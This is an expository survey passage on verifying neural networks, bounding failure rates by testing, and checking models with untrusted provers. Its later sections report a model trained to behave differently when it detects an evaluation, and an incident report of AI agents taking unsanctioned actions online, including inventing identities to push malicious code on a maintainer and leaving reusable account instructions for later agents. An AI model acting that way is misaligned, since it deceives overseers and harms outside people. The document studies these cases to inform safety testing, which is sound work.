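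These are worst-case results, and a network built from a logic formula may look nothing like a trained one. For some other problems in computer science, small random changes to hard instances make them easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that small random changes to a network's weights don't do this for verification. This rules out the idea that the hardness depends on perfectly tuned weights, but networks near a contrived one may still be very different from trained ones.

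If the number of ReLU units is limited to some fixed number k, there are at most 2ᵏ linear programs to solve, and the total time is polynomial in everything else. This is of little use for real networks, which have far too many units.

Having few inputs also helps, but only to a limited extent. In a network with one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, each unit switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary in the input space. These boundaries divide the space into roughly nᵈ regions at most, and the network is linear on each region. With 300 units and 5 inputs, that is about 2.4 × 10¹² regions, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. With the thousands of inputs in even a small image, this advantage disappears. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking the regions one by one is essentially the best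 possible method for several such problems. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

The results so far concern changes to the inputs, but one can also ask whether a network would still be safe if its weights changed slightly, say because of faulty memory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) finds that the difficulty depends on the activation function for questions about inputs and on the arithmetic for questions about weights. In exact arithmetic, some questions about weights are at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A plausible reason is that weights in successive layers multiply each other, which turns linear constraints into polynomial ones.

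### Transformers and the length of the input

Language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of symbols and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions. The sequence can have any length, so the number of inputs is no longer fixed and the question can become undecidable again.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a whole sequence and either accept or reject it. The problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one sequence. This is a simple version of verification, because one can build the encoder to accept exactly the sequences that violate a specification.

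Sälzer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every encoder, whether it accepts some sequence. Their proof uses a tiling problem that no algorithm solves in general. The problem is to decide whether a triangular area of some size can be filled, given a finite set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, and a required first and last tile. They list the tiles row by row as a sequence of symbols. The first two layers of their encoder compute the row and column of each tile, the third compares each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth checks that every comparison succeeded. The encoder therefore accepts some sequence exactly when a valid tiling exists.

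The argument needs sequences of unlimited length and numbers precise enough to store a position in the sequence. A number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the length is enough. The argument fails with a fixed number of bits, because the encoder can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, and a very long accepted sequence contains stretches that can be removed without changing whether the encoder accepts it. If the encoder also represents positions by a repeating pattern, as many transformers do, the shortest accepted sequence is at most exponentially long in the size of the encoder, so an algorithm can search for it.

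| Network | Does any allowed input give a stated output? |
|---|---|
| No activation functions | Solvable in polynomial time |
| ReLU, number of ReLU units fixed in advance | Solvable in polynomial time |
| ReLU, any number of units | NP-complete |
| Encoder, sequences of at most n symbols, n written as n strokes | NP-complete |
| Encoder, sequences of at most n symbols, n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
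| Encoder, fixed precision, repeating position pattern | In NEXPTIME |
| Encoder, fixed precision, any position pattern | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Encoder, any length, precision unlimited or growing with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a proposed solution takes at most exponential time to check. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only a conjecture. The two rows with a length limit differ because a limit of a billion takes only 30 binary digits to write down, so the sequences can be exponentially longer than the problem's description.

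Deployed language models have a maximum input length and fixed precision, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to a single pass through the model. If we count the maximum length as part of the problem's size, finding a bad input is in NP, because we can check a proposed input quickly by running the model once. The search can still be hard. A model that distinguishes 50,000 symbols has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 symbols.

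Sälzer and colleagues proved their hardness results for hardmax attention, which attends only to the positions with the highest score. They left open whether the results also hold for softmax, the smoother version used in practice. The current version of *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for softmax too, if the precision is finite but has no fixed limit. The paper also proves that, for a simplified kind of attention, deciding whether two transformers accept the same sequences is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows exponentially in the worst case. This matters for proving that a compressed or retrained model behaves exactly like the original.

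### Quick checks that sometimes give no answer

A verifier that always gives a verdict has to split units into cases when other methods fail. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts such complete verifiers, which take exponential time in the worst case, with incomplete ones, which run in polynomial time by replacing the network with a simpler approximation. An incomplete verifier can still be sound, because the approximation includes every output the network can produce, and possibly others. If the approximation contains no forbidden output, the network can't produce one.

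The simplest approximation uses interval bounds, which track only the smallest and largest values each unit could have. In the two-unit network above, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2. Interval bounds therefore show that f is at most 4. The true maximum is 2, because the units share their inputs and can't both output 2. The method misses this because it bounds each unit separately.

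A better approximation keeps a connection between each unit's input and its output. Over the range from −2 to 2, the graph of ReLU is a bent line through the points (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The smallest convex shape that contains it is the triangle with these three corners. (A shape is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) The upper edge of the triangle gives y ≤ (z + 2)/2 for a unit with input z and output y. Adding this up for both units gives

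f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This is better than 4 but still does not prove that f stays below 2.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both units receive 1 and output 1, but the triangle allows each to output 1.5.

More computing time cannot improve this bound if the method approximates each unit separately by a convex shape, because every such shape contains the triangle and therefore allows the outputs of 1.5. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. The gap also grows with the size of the network. If ten copies of the example with separate inputs are added together, the true maximum is 20, but the triangles give a bound of 30 and interval bounds give 40. In a deep network, loose bounds on one layer also widen the ranges in the next, which makes the triangles there larger.

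The barrier applies only to methods that treat units one at a time. A constraint on both units together, such as y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, excludes the false maximum. Splitting the units into active and inactive cases also works, because the approximation is exact once every unit's case is known. But finding enough joint constraints or checking enough cases can take exponential time, which was the original difficulty.

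Modern complete verifiers combine the two approaches. They first compute quick bounds, and if these don't prove the property, they split one unit into its two cases and compute the bounds again in each. This method is called branch and bound. Verifiers stop splitting a case once its bounds prove the property, so the amount of work depends largely on how tight the bounds are.

### From real numbers to the deployed network

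The proofs above treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can define slightly different functions on different machines.

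In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds hold for the rounded outputs the network produces on the machine that runs it. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants. They also built networks that behave differently depending on the order and precision of the arithmetic, and these misled every verifier they tested.

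Those networks were deliberately designed so that rounding would invalidate proofs about them, so the result doesn't show that this happens often with ordinary networks. It matters most when the person verifying a network doesn't trust its supplier. Rounding can also cause errors inside the verifier. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents an efficient search for inputs that violate properties two verifiers had supposedly proved. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that Reluplex, which also rounds, does not guarantee soundness. One solution is to prove properties of the rounded computation itself, but Szász and colleagues argue that this is much harder, and such a proof holds only for the computing environment it describes.

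Earlier editions of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the specification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that one tool could therefore prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases could still come out differently on another system.

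### What verifiers have achieved

The networks that Katz and colleagues verified were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier tests had covered 1.5 million simulated encounters.

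Reluplex checked ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks, for a total of 171 questions. It proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The questions it solved took about 244 hours in total, and one of them took 50 hours. For the property that needed the most splitting, it split units about 37,000 times per network on average, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the cases of the others often followed automatically.

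The worst case did not occur for these networks, but proof time depended heavily on how many inputs the property covered. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, which means that changing a given input by less than a set amount doesn't change the network's advice. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about 4 hours for changes of up to 0.1. They could prove global robustness, which covers all inputs at once, only on small networks. That proof compares two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and it no longer limits the inputs to a small region.

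The counterexamples also revealed a problem with the specifications. Of the 36, 35 concerned a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The networks' behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because they tend to repeat their previous advice and the rule hadn't allowed for that. The other counterexample was a real discrepancy between a network and the table it was meant to replace, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

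Tools and benchmarks have grown since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 sets of benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 competition had 11 teams. A set of benchmarks may take at most 6 hours in total, for example 100 questions at 3.6 minutes each, so the 50-hour proof from 2017 would far exceed the limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, runs branch and bound on graphics processors and adds joint constraints on several units to overcome the convex relaxation barrier.

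The scoring treats a claim to have found a violation differently from a claim to have proved that there are none. Nobody knows the right answer to most questions in advance. When tools disagree, the one claiming a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If it doesn't, the organisers accept the other tool's claim of a proof. An incorrect proof could therefore earn points if no other tool finds an input that refutes it.

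The 2026 benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, along with image classifiers and a vision transformer. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, if its six hidden layers are equally large. The largest standard image classifier on the list, VGG-16, has about 138 million. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and about 13 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Comparing network sizes also makes verifiers look more capable than they are, since a benchmark can include a large network but cover only tiny changes to a few inputs.

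Even with faster verifiers, engineers would still have to specify a property to prove. For ACAS Xu, they can write "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn" as a few inequalities. But the proof covers only the advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advice prevents collisions, which requires a model of how the aircraft move and a proof about the whole control loop, such as a barrier certificate.

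Properties of images are harder to state formally. Sälzer and Lange give the example of a network that looks for broken bones in X-rays. Nobody can write "the picture shows a bone with a hairline fracture" as linear inequalities over pixels, so researchers usually prove local robustness around particular pictures instead. Such a proof shows that small changes to a picture don't alter the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. Even local robustness is awkward to apply to language models, because a prompt consists of separate symbols and changing a single word can reverse its meaning. A property such as "the output never contains this exact string" is easy to state precisely, but no verifier can check "the advice is not harmful" until someone turns it into a condition on the model's outputs.

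## Bounding a failure rate by testing

Testing is still possible when a network is too large for a verifier, or when nobody can write its specification as inequalities. A tester needs only a way to tell success from failure, not the system's code. Tests can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate, and a short calculation gives the number of tests needed.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, or about 3. So if p were larger than 3/n, the system would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

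The pole-balancing network that succeeded in all 100 test runs could therefore still fail from almost 3% of random starts. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

For a system that runs continuously, hours of operation take the place of trials. Showing that it fails at most once in a billion hours requires about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

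The rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use. A test suite of 1,000 items that consists of 10 scenarios in 100 nearly identical versions each may contain only 10 independent trials. Passing every item would then give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, not 0.3%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how doubt about whether successive miles are independent affects an assessment of driverless cars. It finds that confidence in the car can approach certainty when the record includes some failures. A plausible reason is that a record without failures also fits a car whose failure-free miles come in long streaks, and scattered failures help to rule this out.

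### Software that must almost never fail

Designers of life-critical systems sometimes aim for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether software meets such a target. Software doesn't wear out, so the randomness in their model comes from the inputs. At ten inputs a second, the software can fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the target would take three times as long.

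If a system receives inputs rarely, testers can save time by skipping the idle periods between them. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.14 million years of testing would take 16 months. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. Butler and Finelli add that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The same is true of many tests of language models.

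Another approach is to extrapolate from a program's repair history. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years of testing.

Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 10 billion. But if just 1% of one program's failures coincide with the other's, both fail on one input in 10 million, which is a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at this level, because the joint failures are too rare to observe.

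Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. If the prior treats every rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To be 95% sure that it will survive the next billion hours, one would need to have seen it run for 19 billion hours without failure. A more favourable prior reduces the hours needed, but the confidence then comes from the prior and not from the tests.

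According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Driverless cars

People accept a much higher failure rate from drivers than from flight control software. In the United States, human drivers are involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The figure follows from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an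 hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July. Reaching that distance would settle the question only if none of those miles involved a death. Waymo's published totals combine fatal and serious-injury crashes, and the company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

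The evidence on more common outcomes is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. Even at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers.

The company made these calculations itself, but based them on crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records for the same areas, exclude motorways, and probably miss some crashes. An independent analysis by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

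### Retraining and changing inputs

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. Strictly, the 3/n rule applies to one fixed system, so the mileage count restarts with each new version. If a new version had driven all of the roughly 51 million miles between April and June without a death, its fatality rate could still be 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

Discarding the old record entirely would be too pessimistic, because most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged. But that is an assumption, and miles driven before the update can't be used to check it. The assumption is also harder to defend for a neural network than for a conventional program. A programmer who repairs one function can often show which other parts of the program depend on it, whereas retraining can change every weight. A controller that keeps learning while in use needs data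 to learn from, and it also never has a fixed version to test.

The inputs can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose a model passes 3 million tests, which bounds its failure rate on such inputs at one in a million. If one in a thousand inputs in real use is of a kind the tests never included, the model could fail on all of them. Its failure rate would then be one in a thousand, and more tests of the old kind would not reveal it.

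The no-free-lunch theorem applies to testers as well as learners, so testers also need assumptions about inputs they haven't seen. Suppose a system has a million possible inputs, every pattern of passes and failures is equally likely, and the system passes tests on 1,000 inputs. Half of the patterns that fit these results include a failure on any given untested input. The tests therefore provide no information about the other 999,000 inputs.

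This is consistent with the 3/n rule, under which 1,000 passes on randomly chosen inputs limit the failure rate to about 0.3%. The rule guarantees only that any given bad system would rarely pass that many tests by luck. If every pattern is equally likely, almost every system fails on about half of its inputs, so a tester who sees 1,000 passes should still attribute them to luck. To conclude that the system is probably good, the tester has to assume that good systems were not extremely rare to begin with. If the tests were not chosen at random, the tester also has to assume something about how the system behaves on similar inputs.

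### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies whether tests can identify a model's "alignment hypothesis", which specifies how it would behave in every possible interaction. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
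- The model's behaviour may depend on cues that correlate with being in a test.
- There are two hypotheses that agree on all tested interactions and disagree on others.

It follows that no test limited to those interactions can distinguish the two hypotheses.

The last assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The proof works without the cues, since any two systems that agree on everything the tester observes will produce the same results. The cues make it more plausible that such a pair exists, because a model that can follow one rule when it detects a test and another when it doesn't has no need to memorise the test questions. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility.

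To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when prompts only implied one. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this difference, but the training was designed to produce it, so the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by accident.

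A second result limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether the interaction is a test. If tests and real interactions are equally common, I ranges from 0, when the observations give no clue, to about 0.69, when they give it away completely. The probability of any given action then differs between tests and real use by at most

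√(2I)

Guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point requires I ≤ 0.00005, which is hard for an artificial test to meet. Sampling test interactions from real use is one way to approach this standard. If the model cannot distinguish the sampled interactions from the rest, the 3/n rule applies again. The tests still won't show how the model behaves in every interaction, but they can put an upper bound on how often it violates the specification. This is practical for chat conversations, but hard for tasks where a failure during the test would cause harm.

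### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

Tests of AI agents often involve far fewer trials than these calculations require. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks, on which seven models attempted hacking challenges in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst of these, the agent tried to slip malicious code into publicly used software by inventing several identities and pressing a maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

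Even if none of the 122 runs had included an unsanctioned action, the 95% upper bound on the rate would have been 2.4%. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would take unsanctioned action in 24,000 of them. AISI would need about 3 million runs without an incident to show that the rate is below one in a million.

The overall rate was 8%, but rates also differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had incidents in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs between them, but this is compatible with a rate of up to 6.6%.

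Even these figures are valid only if the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. The results therefore don't provide an estimate of how often the publicly available versions would behave this way. They do prove that the behaviour is possible, but one run would have been enough to show that.

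### A gate for systems that modify themselves

If every update needs its own tests, a system that keeps modifying itself needs them indefinitely. In the preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate can keep approving changes forever while the total risk stays limited. At step n, the gate approves an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe change with probability TPRₙ (the true positive rate). Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of all TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the gate never effectively stops approving safe changes.

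The main theorem concerns gates that classify changes by some measured features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features, a standard inequality gives

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. A stricter gate must therefore also reject more safe changes. For example, if δₙ shrinks like 1/n² and β is 3/4, then TPRₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum. The same happens for every δₙ that shrinks like a power of n greater than 1, provided that the overlap is strong enough.

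Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem does not cover some slower schedules. If δₙ is 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is still finite, and the best classifier may be able to approve safe changes forever. So the impossibility depends partly on how fast the designer requires the risk to fall.

A second result applies to any schedule over a limited number of steps. With a million proposed changes and a total risk budget of 1, a classifier approves at most about 87 safe changes, while a proof-based gate that approves half of them approves 500,000. The figure of 87 assumes that the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. The same formula gives about 40,000 at three standard deviations and about 600,000 at five, which is more than the proof-based gate approves. Scrivens reports separations of less than 0.1 in three test systems, which would make a classifier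 nearly useless there. But the separation depends on the chosen features, and better ones might increase it.

A gate that approves a change only after proving it safe has δₙ = 0, so the theorem doesn't restrict it. Scrivens describes one that approves any change small enough to be safe, given a bound on how sensitive the system's behaviour is to its parameters. On the language model GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters, this gate approved 35% of safe changes. However, its guarantee relied on an estimate of the sensitivity rather than a proven bound.

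Classifiers and proofs differ less than the theorem suggests. The size of a change is a measurable feature, and no change below the gate's threshold is unsafe, so the theorem's assumption of overlap fails. A classifier that used this feature with the same threshold would do as well as the proof-based gate. Either method's performance depends on knowing a region that contains only safe changes, and a proof is one way to establish that a region is safe. The theorem's count of approved changes also includes those that don't improve the system.

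### Adding other evidence

Before engineers test a system, they have usually reviewed its design, run simulations and observed earlier versions, and a Bayesian prior can include this evidence. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and assumptions added only to complete the prior can make the reasoning dangerously unsound.

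The proposed remedy is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³". The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit this belief (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most g, and wants to show that it is at most some higher rate b. The least favourable prior places probability θ at exactly g and the rest just above b. After n miles without a failure, the odds that the rate is at most b are

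θ/(1 − θ) · e^((b − g)n)

Let b be the human fatality rate and g a tenth of it. The number of miles needed for 95% confidence then depends on θ as follows:

| Prior confidence that the car is at least ten times safer than a human driver | Miles without a death needed to show that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 520 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

The test takes about a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated if prior confidence is strong. It takes more if prior confidence is weak, because the method uses the worst case for everything the assessor has not specified. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the system is ten times better than required still needs about 830 million hours of testing, or 95,000 years.

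*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing needed for driverless cars to a feasible amount. The assessor still has to justify that confidence, which is one purpose of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it can combine test results with design reviews, simulations and proofs. A proof that covers some of the inputs removes the need to sample those inputs, and an untrusted party can supply it as long as the assessor can check it.

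Waymo uses such an approach to approve new software, and treats its crash statistics as a check after release. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the drivers. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, for which the road record is still too short. But the study included only crashes that humans had, so it cannot reveal situations that are easy for people and dangerous for the software.

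## Checking a learned model with the help of an untrusted prover

An assessor who can check an untrusted party's proofs can verify far more by also asking that party questions, especially ones it can't predict.

### Questioning a prover that may lie

Suppose a wine expert claims that two wines taste different, but the person testing the claim can't taste any difference. The tester secretly tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass from it and asks the expert which wine it is. If the claim is true, the expert is right every time. If the wines are identical, the expert can only guess, with a ½ chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is (½)²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

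The tester is now convinced, but still can't tell the wines apart. The coin tosses have to stay secret, because an expert who saw them could pass the test with two identical wines.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time exchanges messages with a much more powerful prover. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) credits the concept to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. Completeness here means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that any prover, whatever its strategy, has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

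Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. Verifying a ReLU network is one of these problems. So even if a compliant network has no short certificate of compliance, a powerful enough prover can convince a fast verifier by answering its questions. But the honest prover may need exponential time to compute the answers. Researchers who study learning therefore usually want doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover also runs in polynomial time. Soundness must still hold against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

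### Is this model nearly the best available?

Data is scarce for a client who pays a company to collect it and train a model. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) ask whether the client can check the result with much less data than training takes. They point out that a cryptographic proof that the company ran the training program correctly would not be enough, because the company might have used skewed data or the program might have produced a bad model.

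In their setting, a hypothesis h is a rule that labels each input 0 or 1, and its loss L(h) is the probability that it mislabels a random input. Let L(H) be the lowest loss that any hypothesis in a class H can reach. The verifier wants a hypothesis with

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification is an interactive proof of this property. With probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier obtains such a hypothesis if the prover is honest, and either obtains one or rejects if the prover is dishonest.

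Checking is easy if some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. The verifier tests the proposed model on its own random examples and accepts if the error rate is below about 0.9ε. This takes on the order of 1/ε² examples however complicated the class is. Learning takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. Since d can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit to how many examples checking can save. This is ordinary testing, and the prover only supplies the model.

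Checking a model is harder when the error of the best hypothesis is unknown. A model that mislabels 15% of inputs might be close to the best in its hypothesis class or far from it, and testing the model alone doesn't show which.

The prover can help by giving the client numbers to check. Suppose a medical test gives a score from 0 to 100, and the class consists of rules that declare a patient ill if the score is at or above some cut-off. The prover proposes a cut-off of 50 and claims that 10% of all patients are ill but score below 50, and that another 10% are healthy but score 50 or more. The client can check both numbers with a modest sample. If they are right, every cut-off mislabels at least 10% of patients, because a cut-off of 50 or higher misses everyone in the first group and a cut-off of 50 or lower misdiagnoses everyone in the second. The cut-off of 50 mislabels both groups, or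 20% of patients, so the client knows that it errs at most twice as often as the best cut-off.

Goldwasser and colleagues call such a pair of groups a certificate of loss. If scores vary continuously, some cut-off makes the two groups equally large, so the prover can always give a guarantee within a factor of two.

Suppose there are d separate cut-offs, say one for each of d hospitals. The certificate then has d parts, and estimating the size of every group would take about d examples. But the verifier only has to check that the sizes the prover claims match the real ones, which takes about √d examples. For a million cut-offs, that is on the order of a thousand examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The saving comes from the prover, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a verifier working alone needs about d examples, whether the task is to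 learn cut-offs within the same factor of two or only to estimate how good the best ones are.

A prover can also let the verifier use data that is easier to collect. Some classes seem to require membership queries, in which the learner chooses an input and asks for its label, and each query might mean running an experiment. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol in which the prover runs the queries and the verifier has only random labelled examples. The verifier mixes in questions whose answers it already knows from its own examples. The prover can't tell which these are, so it risks getting caught whenever it lies. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) improves this protocol so that the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of input variables. Both versions assume that all inputs are equally likely.

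### Where the prover saves little or nothing

For some classes, checking takes about as many examples as learning. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the correct label is always 1, but every hypothesis in the class assigns 0 to exactly half of the possible inputs. The best hypothesis assigns 0 to inputs that rarely occur. To confirm that a hypothesis is nearly the best, the verifier must determine which inputs are rare, and this takes about d examples whatever data the prover has. The result applies only if the verifier must choose a hypothesis from the class itself.

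In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2026) prove a weaker bound that covers every class. The verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² labelled examples, even if the prover knows the distribution and the verifier may choose any hypothesis. Learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples, so a prover can reduce the dependence on d from linear to √d, but no further.

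The proof considers d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In one case, all labels are fair coin tosses and every hypothesis has a loss of ½. In the other, each input has one label that is slightly more likely, and a hypothesis that always predicts the likelier label has a loss of ½ − ε. In the second case, a dishonest prover could offer a useless hypothesis and claim that the labels are coin tosses. To refute this, the verifier has to detect the bias in its own examples. It doesn't know which label is likelier for each input, so if it sees each input only once, the labels look like coin tosses in both cases. It has to see some inputs at least twice, and repeats only start to appear after about √d examples, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

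Gur and colleagues give a protocol in which a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class, provided that the honest prover has unlimited computing power. This seems to contradict the lower bound. The likely explanation is that each of their inputs has a single correct label, while in the lower bound the same input can have different labels in different examples.

Mutreja and Shafer also describe a protocol for rules that label an input 1 if it lies in one of d intervals. The verifier needs only on the order of √d examples, but the honest prover needs on the order of d², more than it would need just to learn a good rule. A company that offered verifiable training this way would have to collect the extra data to reduce the amount its clients need.

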